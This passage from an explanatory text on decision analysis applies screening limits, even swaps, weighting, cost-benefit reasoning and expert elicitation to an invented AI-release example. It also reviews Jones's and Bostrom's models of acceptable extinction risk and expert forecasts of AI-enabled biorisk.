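Dropping A, unlike dropping D, requires a value judgement. Compared with B, A offers 10 million more useful tasks and refuses far fewer honest users, but it is likely to cause eight more serious incidents. Applying the limit means judging that the extra tasks and fairer treatment are not worth those incidents. Someone who disagrees can accept every figure in the table and still choose A. The limit would also rule out an option with six incidents and a billion useful tasks, which even the network manager might want to consider.

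Choosing a number like five takes judgment, even if it has a factual basis that may make it seem more objective. For example, if five is how many serious incidents the company's response team can handle in a year, somebody still has to decide that the company should never exceed that number, and should not hire more people to raise it.

People can agree that A should be ruled out without agreeing on the limit. Any maximum from four up to just under 12 removes A and leaves the other three, so one person might favour five and another ten. A maximum of three would also remove B, and a maximum of one would leave only E. If the network manager wants one of these stricter limits, her disagreement with the head of sales is about B and C, and the company should discuss it openly rather than let whoever picks the number settle it.

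Cook and colleagues use limits to rule out options in an example about managing a river. The most thorough of seven proposals cut flooding by 80%, more than any other, but exceeded the budget. Another would have tripled the number of floods downstream. The managers excluded both, although the budget was an earlier decision that someone might change, while the extra floods would harm people downstream. When a limit rules out an otherwise excellent option, it is worth asking who set the limit and whether they would set it there again.

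All seven proposals seemed acceptable until the managers saw the consequences. A limit set in advance is harder to bend in favour of a preferred option, but the people who set it don't yet know what they are giving up. A company could set its limits first and allow changes later, provided it records who asked for each change and which options the change saved.

The company should also be clear that a limit of five *expected* incidents a year is a limit on the average, so some years could have more. If incidents happen independently of one another, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of more than five is about 21% for B, 2% for C and well under 1% for E. If the company meant that a year must almost never have more than five incidents, B should have failed. Incidents may also cluster, for example if many criminals learn the same trick, and the worst years would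 then be worse than the Poisson distribution predicts.

### When the order of elimination matters

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people often choose by adding limits until only one option is left, a process he called elimination by aspects. Hauser explains in *Agendas and Consumer Choice* that someone choosing a car might first pick an aspect, such as high mileage, and eliminate every car that lacks it, then repeat this with other aspects until one car is left. *Jack All Trades or Master of One* (2006) classes this as a noncompensatory strategy, because a strength in one respect can't make up for a weakness in another.

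Suppose the company had not ruled out A and was choosing between A, B and C by elimination. It requires at least 85 million useful tasks, no more than five expected incidents, and no more than 3% of legitimate requests refused. Each option fails one requirement. A has too many expected incidents, B refuses too many requests, and C completes too few tasks.

| Demands applied first and second | Demand never applied | Option left |
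|---|---|---|
| Tasks and incidents | Refusals | B |
| Tasks and refusals | Incidents | A |
| Incidents and refusals | Tasks | C |

After two demands only one option is left, so the company stops. Any of the three can win, depending on which demand comes last.

In Tversky's model the order is partly random. The chance that a person turns to an aspect next is proportional to its importance $u$, compared with the other aspects that could still eliminate something:

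$$P(\text{aspect } i \text{ is next}) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With invented importances of 3 for incidents, 2 for tasks and 1 for refusals, the company would choose B about 58% of the time, C 27% and A 15%. So it would sometimes choose A, even though it cares most about incidents and A has by far the most of them.

Someone else may also impose the order, which Hauser then calls an agenda. Hauser gives the example of a hiring committee that chooses a field of research first and then a candidate within it. The committee may never interview the best candidate if she works in another field. Hauser analysed individual consumers' choices, not boardroom votes, but the person who chairs a release meeting has the same kind of influence. "Release or not" is itself an agenda, because it makes people choose between two groups of options before looking at what each contains.

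If the company applies every limit to every option, the same options remain whichever limit it applies first. If none remain, as in this case, the company must openly relax a limit or find a new option.

### A capability threshold as a screening limit

In most company policies, a capability threshold rules out only releases that lack certain safeguards, so it limits combinations of levers. If the model in the release example is above its company's threshold, the policy might rule out releasing it to everyone with light filters, which would eliminate option A before anybody had estimated its 12 incidents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds a stricter limit, a level of capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however tightly they control access.

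This makes a threshold useful early in the process. The company can test what a model can do before release, but it can only forecast incidents. It can also commit to a threshold before it knows how much money a particular model would bring in, when it has less reason to make excuses. And the head of sales can't get around the threshold by promising another 50 million useful tasks.

The threshold is only a rough way to avoid harm, so the company should also keep its limit on incidents. Without that limit, A would pass if the model were slightly below the threshold. The company should also apply the threshold to particular combinations of access and safeguards, because banning the release of any model above it would rule out E as well as A. It would still have to justify where it sets the threshold, which is difficult when nobody can say how likely the harm is.

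A threshold must also hold when every option fails it. In elimination by aspects, a person who finds that none of the remaining options has the desired aspect moves on to another aspect. A company that treated its threshold this way would drop it in the situation it was written for. If no plan has the required safeguards, the company has to build better safeguards or hold the model back.

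## How are the remaining options compared?

In the release example, the company has dropped option D, which C beats outright, and has ruled out A because of its 12 expected incidents. That leaves B, C and E. B completes the most useful tasks and E has the fewest serious incidents, so to choose among the three, the company must decide how much of one objective it would give up for another.

### Even swaps

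In an even swap, a person changes an option's result on one objective and adjusts its result on another to compensate, so that the option is worth as much to them as before. John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa introduced the method in *Even swaps* (1998) for managers whose objectives have no common unit. They offered a reliable way to make trades, but warned that the hard choices about value would remain.

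Options B and C both put users at level 3 on the dependence scale, so the company can ignore dependence for now. It asks how many of B's tasks it would give up to cut B's refusals from 5% to 3%. The answer should cover only the unfairness to honest users, not the lost work. Suppose it is 4 million tasks (all figures in this example are invented).

| Option | Useful tasks (millions) | Expected serious incidents | Legitimate requests refused (%) |
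|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90 | 4 | 5 |
| B after the swap | 86 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 3 |

The imaginary B in the second row is worth as much to the company as the real one, and it ties with C on refusals. It has 6 million more tasks than C and two more incidents. C is therefore better if avoiding an incident is worth more than 3 million tasks, and B is better if avoiding one is worth less.

The only number left for the head of sales and the hospital's network manager to argue about is how many tasks an avoided incident is worth, and they may not need to agree on it. If he thinks it is worth 5 million tasks and she thinks 50 million, both should choose C.

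The method needs very little information about what people value. In *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, Bhattacharjya and Kephart describe a manager choosing between two final job candidates, Alice and Chris. Alice has six years' experience to Chris's two, and her references score 5 out of 5 to his 4. They tie on communication, but Chris scores 4 for technical skills and Alice only 3. The manager decides she would trade one year of Alice's experience for one more point in technical skills. With five years' experience and a 4 for technical skills, this hypothetical Alice matches or beats Chris on everything, so the real Alice gets the job. The manager never had to say how much references matter. Her estimate of the trade didn't need to be accurate either, because Alice would still have won if the extra point had been worth four years.

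Some swaps are impossible. If the network manager values an avoided incident at 50 million tasks, she would have to take 100 million tasks from B to offset two fewer incidents, and B has only 86 million after the first swap. Bhattacharjya and Kephart prove that, for people whose values add up across objectives, the opposite swap is then possible. She can lower B's tasks to 80 million, the same as C's, and remove 0.12 of an incident to compensate. C is then the better option because it has 2 incidents and B has 3.88.

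People may also give inconsistent answers to a swap and its reverse, according to behavioural studies that Bhattacharjya and Kephart cite. The company could check for this by asking how many tasks it would give up to cut refusals from 5% to 3%, and then how far refusals would have to fall to make up for losing 4 million tasks. If the answers don't match, they give a range for the trade-off instead of a single number.

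A range of values for cutting refusals may be enough to choose between B and C. If cutting refusals is worth 2 million tasks, the dividing line between them rises from 3 million tasks per incident to 4 million, and if it is worth 6 million, the line falls to 2 million. Anyone who values an avoided incident at more than 5 million tasks will choose C even if they don't care about refusals.

### Adding up the objectives

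With more options, it is quicker to score them all with one formula. The usual choice is the weighted sum that explained why everyone could drop D, which is called an additive value function:

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(x_i(a))$$

Here $x_i(a)$ is the result of option $a$ on objective $i$, and $v_i$ converts that result to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The weight $w_i$ is how much going from worst to best on objective $i$ matters compared with going from worst to best on the other objectives.

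In the release example it is easier to measure everything in millions of useful tasks:

$$V = \text{tasks} - w \times \text{incidents} - 2 \times \text{percentage points refused} - s \times \text{dependence level}$$

The 2 comes from the swap, in which two percentage points were worth 4 million tasks. The company hasn't yet decided on $w$, the value of avoiding one incident, or $s$, the value of lowering dependence by one level. The options score

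$$V(B) = 80 - 4w - 3s, \qquad V(C) = 74 - 2w - 3s, \qquad V(E) = 24 - w - 2s$$

C beats B if $w$ is more than 3, as before. E beats C only if $w + s$ is more than 50, meaning that one fewer incident and one level less dependence are together worth more than 50 million tasks. The head of sales will probably dismiss E at once, but the network manager might not.

Option A, which the limit of five incidents ruled out, scores $98 - 12w - 3s$, so without the limit it would beat B for anyone whose $w$ is below 2.25. B is the best of A, B and C only if $w$ is between 2.25 and 3. Because that range is narrow, a director who favours B because incidents seem fairly unimportant should ask herself whether she would prefer A.

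Adding scores makes sense only if the objectives are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the rate at which a person would trade one objective for another doesn't depend on the results on the rest. This is a stronger condition than the one for a good list of objectives, which requires only that a better result on one objective be better whatever happens on the others. For example, fewer refusals are always better, but a refusal probably does more harm to someone who can no longer work without the model. Cutting refusals by two percentage points might then be worth 4 million tasks at dependence level 3 but only 2 million at level 2, and the formula would give E the wrong score. The even swaps method can handle this, but the person making each swap has to keep the option's other results in mind.

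The formula also gives every incident the same value. Going from 12 incidents to 10 counts as much as going from 4 to 2, and a 2% chance of a hundred incidents counts the same as two certain incidents. A company that considers the 2% chance worse would need a utility function, which describes preferences among gambles.

### What a weight means

To choose between B and C, the head of safety has to say how much of something else she would give up for a given amount of safety. Saying that safety matters most isn't enough, because she could mean that she would give up 1 million tasks to avoid an incident, in which case she should choose B, or 10 million, in which case she should choose C.

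Swing weighting requires people to state the amounts they are comparing. The company imagines an option with the worst result among B, C and E on each objective: 30 million tasks, 4 incidents, 5% refused and dependence at level 3. It then chooses the one result it would most like to improve to the best level among the three. The company gives that improvement, called a swing, 100 points and rates the other swings relative to it. Each weight is the swing's rating divided by the sum of all the ratings.

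Suppose the company values an avoided incident at 5 million tasks and a level of dependence at 10 million. The table gives the company's weights, first for B, C and E, then with A added back.

| Objective | Swing without A | Weight | Swing with A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tasks (millions) | 30 to 90 | 0.67 | 30 to 100 | 0.49 |
| Serious incidents | 4 to 1 | 0.17 | 12 to 1 | 0.38 |
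| Requests refused (%) | 5 to 3 | 0.04 | 5 to 1 | 0.06 |
| Dependence level | 3 to 2 | 0.11 | 3 to 2 | 0.07 |

When option A returns, the swing in incidents is larger, so it should count for more. The weight on incidents more than doubles, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad an incident is.

In experiments that Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber published in 1993, people adjusted their weights too little when the ranges changed. Suppose a director gives tasks and incidents a weight of 0.4 each because both seem important, without looking at the ranges. Her weights make an avoided incident worth 20 million tasks if A is left out of the table, and about 6.4 million if it is included. Whoever decides whether A stays in the table could therefore change how many tasks an avoided incident is worth by a factor of about three.

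Splitting an objective into parts can also distort the weights, as in the radar example. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people gave an objective more total weight when the researchers split it into more detailed parts. If the director had to weight break-ins and fraud separately, she might give each 0.25, raising the total for harm from 0.4 to 0.5. If she lowered the weight on tasks to 0.33 to make room, an avoided incident would be worth 30 million tasks instead of 20 million. A company can avoid this by weighting harm as a whole before dividing that weight among the parts.

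Both errors are easier to catch if somebody converts the weights back into trade-offs. A director may not notice anything odd about giving incidents a weight of 0.4, but she can probably tell whether she would give up 20 million useful tasks to prevent one break-in.

### Putting a price on everything

Cost-benefit analysis converts every expected gain and loss into one common unit, usually money. Where possible, it uses market prices instead of asking stakeholders to set the values. Suppose a useful task saves \$2 of work and a serious incident does \$10 million of damage. Avoiding one incident is then worth 5 million tasks, and the company should choose C. If the damage is less than \$6 million, the company should choose B.

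Some objectives, such as fairness to honest users, have no market price, so the company would have to rely on its own judgement about refusals. Wall and MacKenzie make the same point about defence, where deterrence has no market price. A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses, since programmers' savings can outweigh a hospital's losses even if the hospital gets nothing in return.

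Economists have a method for pricing the risk of death. If 1,000 people would each pay \$10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, they would together pay \$10 million to prevent one expected death. American policymakers use a value of about \$10 million per life. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied this method to the possibility that AI kills everyone.

### Jones on growth and extinction

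Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, society runs an advanced AI for $T$ years. Each year raises everyone's consumption by $g$, which Jones sets at 10%, compared with about 2% a year in American history. Each year also brings a probability $\delta$ that humanity dies out. Survivors keep the higher level of consumption for good. If $u(c)$ is the utility of consuming $c$ per year, society wants to maximise

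$$e^{-\delta T}\, u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving and the second is how good life would then be. Another year of AI puts $\delta\,u(c)$ at risk and adds about $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the value of a little extra consumption. Another year is therefore worth it as long as

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} < \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, because people value a year of life at around \$250,000 and consume around \$40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, the right side is 10, and society should use the AI until the left side rises to 10. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is already below the left side, so society should never start using the AI.

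How quickly the left side rises depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or } \bar{u} + \log c \text{ if } \gamma = 1$$

Being dead counts as zero utility, and the constant $\bar{u}$ makes being alive better than that. The number $\gamma$ measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If $\gamma$ is more than 1, utility never exceeds $\bar{u}$, however rich people become.

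With a yearly risk of 1%, the best choices are as follows.

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | Years of using the AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 |

Two people who agree completely about what the AI would do could therefore accept very different risks. Jones acknowledges that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". At 2%, the answer is zero for all three values of $\gamma$.

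In Jones's second model, society either never adopts the AI or adopts it and takes a single risk of extinction immediately, instead of a risk every year. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, assuming that consumption grows by 2% a year without the AI. With the AI, it either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which he calls a singularity. He also considers the case where the AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from an assumed 100 years to 200.

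| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth (%) | 10% growth and longer lives (%) | Infinite consumption (%) | Infinite consumption and longer lives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

When $\gamma$ is 2, infinite wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk because it can raise utility only slightly. If today's consumption is 1, a value of life of 6 means that life today has a utility of 6 and that $\bar{u}$ is 7, so infinite wealth could raise utility only from 6 to 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept a risk of up to 1 in 7, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would bring about half of the improvement anyway, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

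Longer lives make so much difference because the model puts no similar ceiling on the value of extra years. It values the second hundred years of life as much as the first, apart from any discount for coming later. Jones describes deaths prevented by medicine and deaths from extinction as being "in the same units", so one can offset the other directly.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones lowered the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with $\gamma$ at 2. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that counted for more. With longer lives, it rose from 30.4% to 91.2%. Part of that rise comes from adding up the welfare of everyone alive. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Someone who doesn't think a larger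 population makes the world better therefore has less reason to accept the 91.2%. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover or have children. They would want limits lower than those in his table.

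The model also leaves out safety work. Society might do better to wait until the AI is less dangerous, and the calculation applies only once waiting no longer helps. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, added the possibility of making AI safer during a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the program behind his table of the best pauses, which had sometimes returned a solution that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall. With the error corrected, some pause is best in cases where the original program had missed it. A reader of the first table could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion even though the model was reasonable.

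### Spending to lower the risk

Two years later, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took up safety work. He points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

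If a life is worth \$10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth \$100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Jones calculates that if the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% a year was worthwhile, even with no weight given to future generations.

The \$100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the most a country could spend would remove only a fifth of the risk, that spending would be worth at most \$20,000 per person. Such assumptions also affect the best level of spending. In *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment blog's account of Jones's results, that level is 5.9% of GDP a year if the spending reduces the risk by 20% instead of half, and 29.5% if future generations count.

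The price of a life is also less reliable here than in road safety. Economists infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks, and nobody has observed what a whole society would pay to avoid extinction. DT Next reported that Jones admitted he first found the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". Even so, his conclusion that spending should be much higher is more robust than any of his percentages, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI is worth having.

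### Bostrom on when to launch

Jones's first paper treats life without AI as safe but poorer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasises that everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would lower their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

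$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If people would gain only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom doesn't suggest that society should accept a 97% risk, because it could wait for AI to become safer. But people die while it waits. Let $P$ be the risk of catastrophe at launch, $k$ the rate at which safety work reduces it, and $m_0$ the yearly death rate without superintelligence. Leaving aside the few years that people would live before the launch, waiting stops being worthwhile when

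$$k P = m_0 (1 - P)$$

The left side is how much safer the launch becomes with another year of work. The right side is the share of people who would die during that year, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded and saved them. A life expectancy of 40 years means a death rate of 2.5% a year. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the two sides are equal when $P$ is about 19%. A higher starting risk means a longer wait, but the launch still happens at about 19%.

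*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for each of several sets of assumptions. In the table below, safety work always reduces the risk by 10% a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
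| Life afterwards is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the last row, society launches at a risk of 17.9% or 20.6%. Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion change the delay by years, but the risk at launch remains very high.

Bostrom thinks safety work will probably go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. He therefore favours building it quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the 25% phase ends. However, he chose that schedule himself, and nobody has yet measured how quickly research makes a superintelligence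 safer.

When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best launch date becomes sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by 1.15 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests can therefore be useful even when they don't make the launch safer on average, because they also let society launch a system that looks safe without waiting longer.

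### Why the answers differ

Much of the gap between Jones's acceptable risk of 7% and Bostrom's 97% comes from their assumptions about medicine. If superintelligence doubled life expectancy instead of multiplying it by 35, Bostrom's first formula would give an acceptable risk of 50%, the same as in Jones's simple example. If it made people rich without lengthening their lives, Jones's model would give an acceptable risk of a few percent for anyone with a $\gamma$ of 2 or more.

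What AI could do for medicine and what medicine could do without it are both factual questions. Bostrom grants that if people expected other research to slow ageing by 90% within five years, postponing superintelligence for 50 years might make sense. Those who expect such advances should be much more patient than his main tables suggest.

People also differ in how they value extra centuries. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, as Bostrom acknowledges. He adjusts for this only mildly, applying the same kind of utility function as Jones to years of life and setting $\gamma$ at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Without time discounting, a person with that $\gamma$ would still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the years ahead. Health economists study choices about ordinary illnesses, so applying their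 number to a gamble of this size is a stretch.

The most serious objection is that the comparison counts only existing people. Most parents want their grandchildren to have children, and many people want humanity to continue for its own sake. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. His results describe what would be good for people now alive if nothing else mattered. Someone who also cares about future generations would need a different calculation. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work took that wider view and showed that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk of an existential catastrophe such as extinction.

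Even for existing people, his first formula doesn't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider the plan monstrous. Anyone who objects to it because it sacrifices some people for others can still accept the gamble, but they need a moral rule that isn't in the formula.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little time to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring the launch forward, because they have less to lose and often less time left. Jones's model supports the same conclusion for the poor, who gain more from extra consumption. Both authors make these claims about what would benefit the old, the sick and the poor without having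 asked them.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the date and an attempt to change it could backfire. A badly designed pause might move the work to less careful developers, or let computing power build up and cause a more dangerous jump when the pause ends. Still, Bostrom lists many more ways a pause could go wrong than ways it could help, so Häggström's reading is understandable.

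Neither model was meant for a company releasing a product, but Anthropic's policy of ensuring that the benefits of its AI systems exceed their downsides for the whole world raises the same questions. Using these two models, a company could defend a risk limit of 2% or 97% without changing its estimate of the danger. For outsiders to check its claim that the benefits justify the risk, the company would have to say how much longer it expects people to live because of AI, how much it values extra wealth, and whether it counts people who don't yet exist.

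## What can be done when experts disagree about the facts?

The choice between options B and C in the release example depends on forecasts of four serious incidents for B and two for C. The company can't look these numbers up because it hasn't released the model yet, so it has to ask experts on criminals, hospital networks and the model itself, who will probably disagree.

In structured elicitation, experts estimate privately, compare their reasons, and then estimate privately again. This guards against two risks of calling a meeting, that the first confident speaker will sway the others and that the group will leave with a single number and no record of who doubted it.

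### Separate estimates, then discussion

One version of expert elicitation is called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, explain it to doctors who plan trials for rare diseases and so have little data. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values of a quantity and a best estimate, then states how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in that range.

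Because experts choose different confidence levels, an analyst has to convert their ranges to a common one, such as 80%. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, did this in proportion. If $b$ is the best estimate, $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values, and $m$ is the stated confidence, the new limits are

$$l_{80} = b - (b - l)\,\frac{0.8}{m}, \qquad u_{80} = b + (u - b)\,\frac{0.8}{m}$$

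Suppose a security researcher expects two incidents with option C, gives a range of 1 to 5, and is 60% confident in it. Her 80% range is then about 0.7 to 6.

Next, the experts see everyone's estimates without names and discuss why the estimates differ. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates.

Hemming and colleagues tried this with 76 people, who forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish. The discussion helped clear up misunderstandings. One participant corrected an estimate of 60 starfish per two-minute survey to 0.6, when the true figure was 0.14. In the release example, one expert might count every fraudulent email as a serious incident while another counts only hospital shutdowns, and the company would want to know that before averaging their numbers.

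The researchers later checked 13 of the forecasts. People are well calibrated if their 80% ranges contain the truth about 80% of the time. The typical group's ranges contained it 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, a gain of one correct range out of 13. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate. But every group took part in the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again rather than from the discussion.

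Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so the best forecasters were hard to pick in advance. Groups of five to nine were more accurate than the typical individual, and pooling all 58 people who finished didn't improve accuracy further. A company therefore probably gains more from asking several reasonably informed people than from finding the most eminent one. However, the reef forecasters could draw on years of past measurements, which people forecasting the misuse of a new model lack.

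The company should record the spread of the estimates as well as the average. If five experts forecast 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 incidents with option C, the average is two, but it is also two if they forecast 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. In the second case, the expert who forecast 10 may know that a vetted team has terrible security, and the company should ask that expert why before using the average.

### What biologists expected from safeguards

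In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates of how much AI would raise the risk of an epidemic and how much safeguards would lower it again. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000.

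The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get past safeguards) and the law required companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

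The experts therefore expected the two measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths per year. A company could weigh a figure like that against its filter's computing costs and the requests the filter refuses.

However, an AI company couldn't attribute the whole reduction to its filter, because the 0.4% assumes both measures and the company controls only one of them. The experts were also imagining a world quite different from their own, and the difference between the medians is only a rough guide to how much any one expert thought the safeguards would help.

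### How the forecasts held up

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, reports that the median respondent expected AI to reach that level on the test against virologists only after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters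 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only (%) | Internet and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of 30 superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| Median forecast of 17 virologists | 30 | 40 |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12 | 27 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The percentages correspond to about five successful novices without AI and four with it. These counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they do rule out a success rate near the predicted 27%, which would have been about 21 people. The virologists did worst, but there were so few of them that the differences between groups could be due to chance.

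Sixty-five people answered again after learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of opinion also narrowed a lot from the first round, when a quarter of the panel had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, 200 times as high.

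This panel's starting estimate of 0.3% is odd, because AI had by then passed the virology test, which experts in the earlier survey had said would put the risk at 1.5%. The comparison is loose, since the two surveys asked different people and defined a major outbreak slightly differently. But it suggests caution about forecasts of how an event would change the risk, because people may change their minds less than they expect to.

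The laboratory trial also did not settle how much AI helps. Scale Labs describes another study in which novices with AI consistently did better than novices with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several tests. Those novices worked on a computer, whereas Active Site's had to keep human cells alive. Newer models might also help more. Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

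### Building a risk estimate from its parts

A researcher can break a risk into parts and estimate each one. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) did this for attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus. He estimated how many people have relevant training, what share could make a virus, how many of those the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

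He then compared today's risk with the risk in a future where AI helps with planning and enables another 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his report and gave their own estimates. The table shows the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without the new AI abilities (%) | With them (%) |
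|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15 (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.0 (0.15 to 13) |
| Median reviewer | 0.1 (0.01 to 1) | 0.6 (0.1 to 3.3) |

Righetti's highest estimate of the risk with AI is more than 80 times his lowest. But his comparison of the risks with and without AI is probably more reliable than either estimate alone, because both share some of their most uncertain assumptions. If he has overestimated how often an attack becomes an epidemic, both risks are too high by the same factor, and AI still makes an attack about seven times as likely. The reviewers gave similar figures, but this is only mild support because they had already seen his analysis.

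Breaking up the estimate also shows which evidence would change it. Righetti defines his laboratory threshold by the result of a randomised trial. Active Site's trial used simpler tasks than making influenza, but its results give no reason to think that mid-2025 models had crossed that threshold.

A company can estimate cyber risk in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 criminal groups would sign up for option B. One in ten would attempt a serious attack with the model's help, the filter would fail to stop a quarter of those, and 40% of the remaining attacks would succeed only because of the model:

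$$400 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 \times 0.4 = 4 \text{ incidents}$$

If each of the four numbers could be half or double the estimate, the errors partly cancel as long as they are independent. The product is then uncertain by a factor of about $2^{\sqrt{4}} = 4$ each way, which gives a range of 1 to 16 incidents that includes the company's limit of five. Someone who sees only the 4 in the table would think B had comfortably passed.

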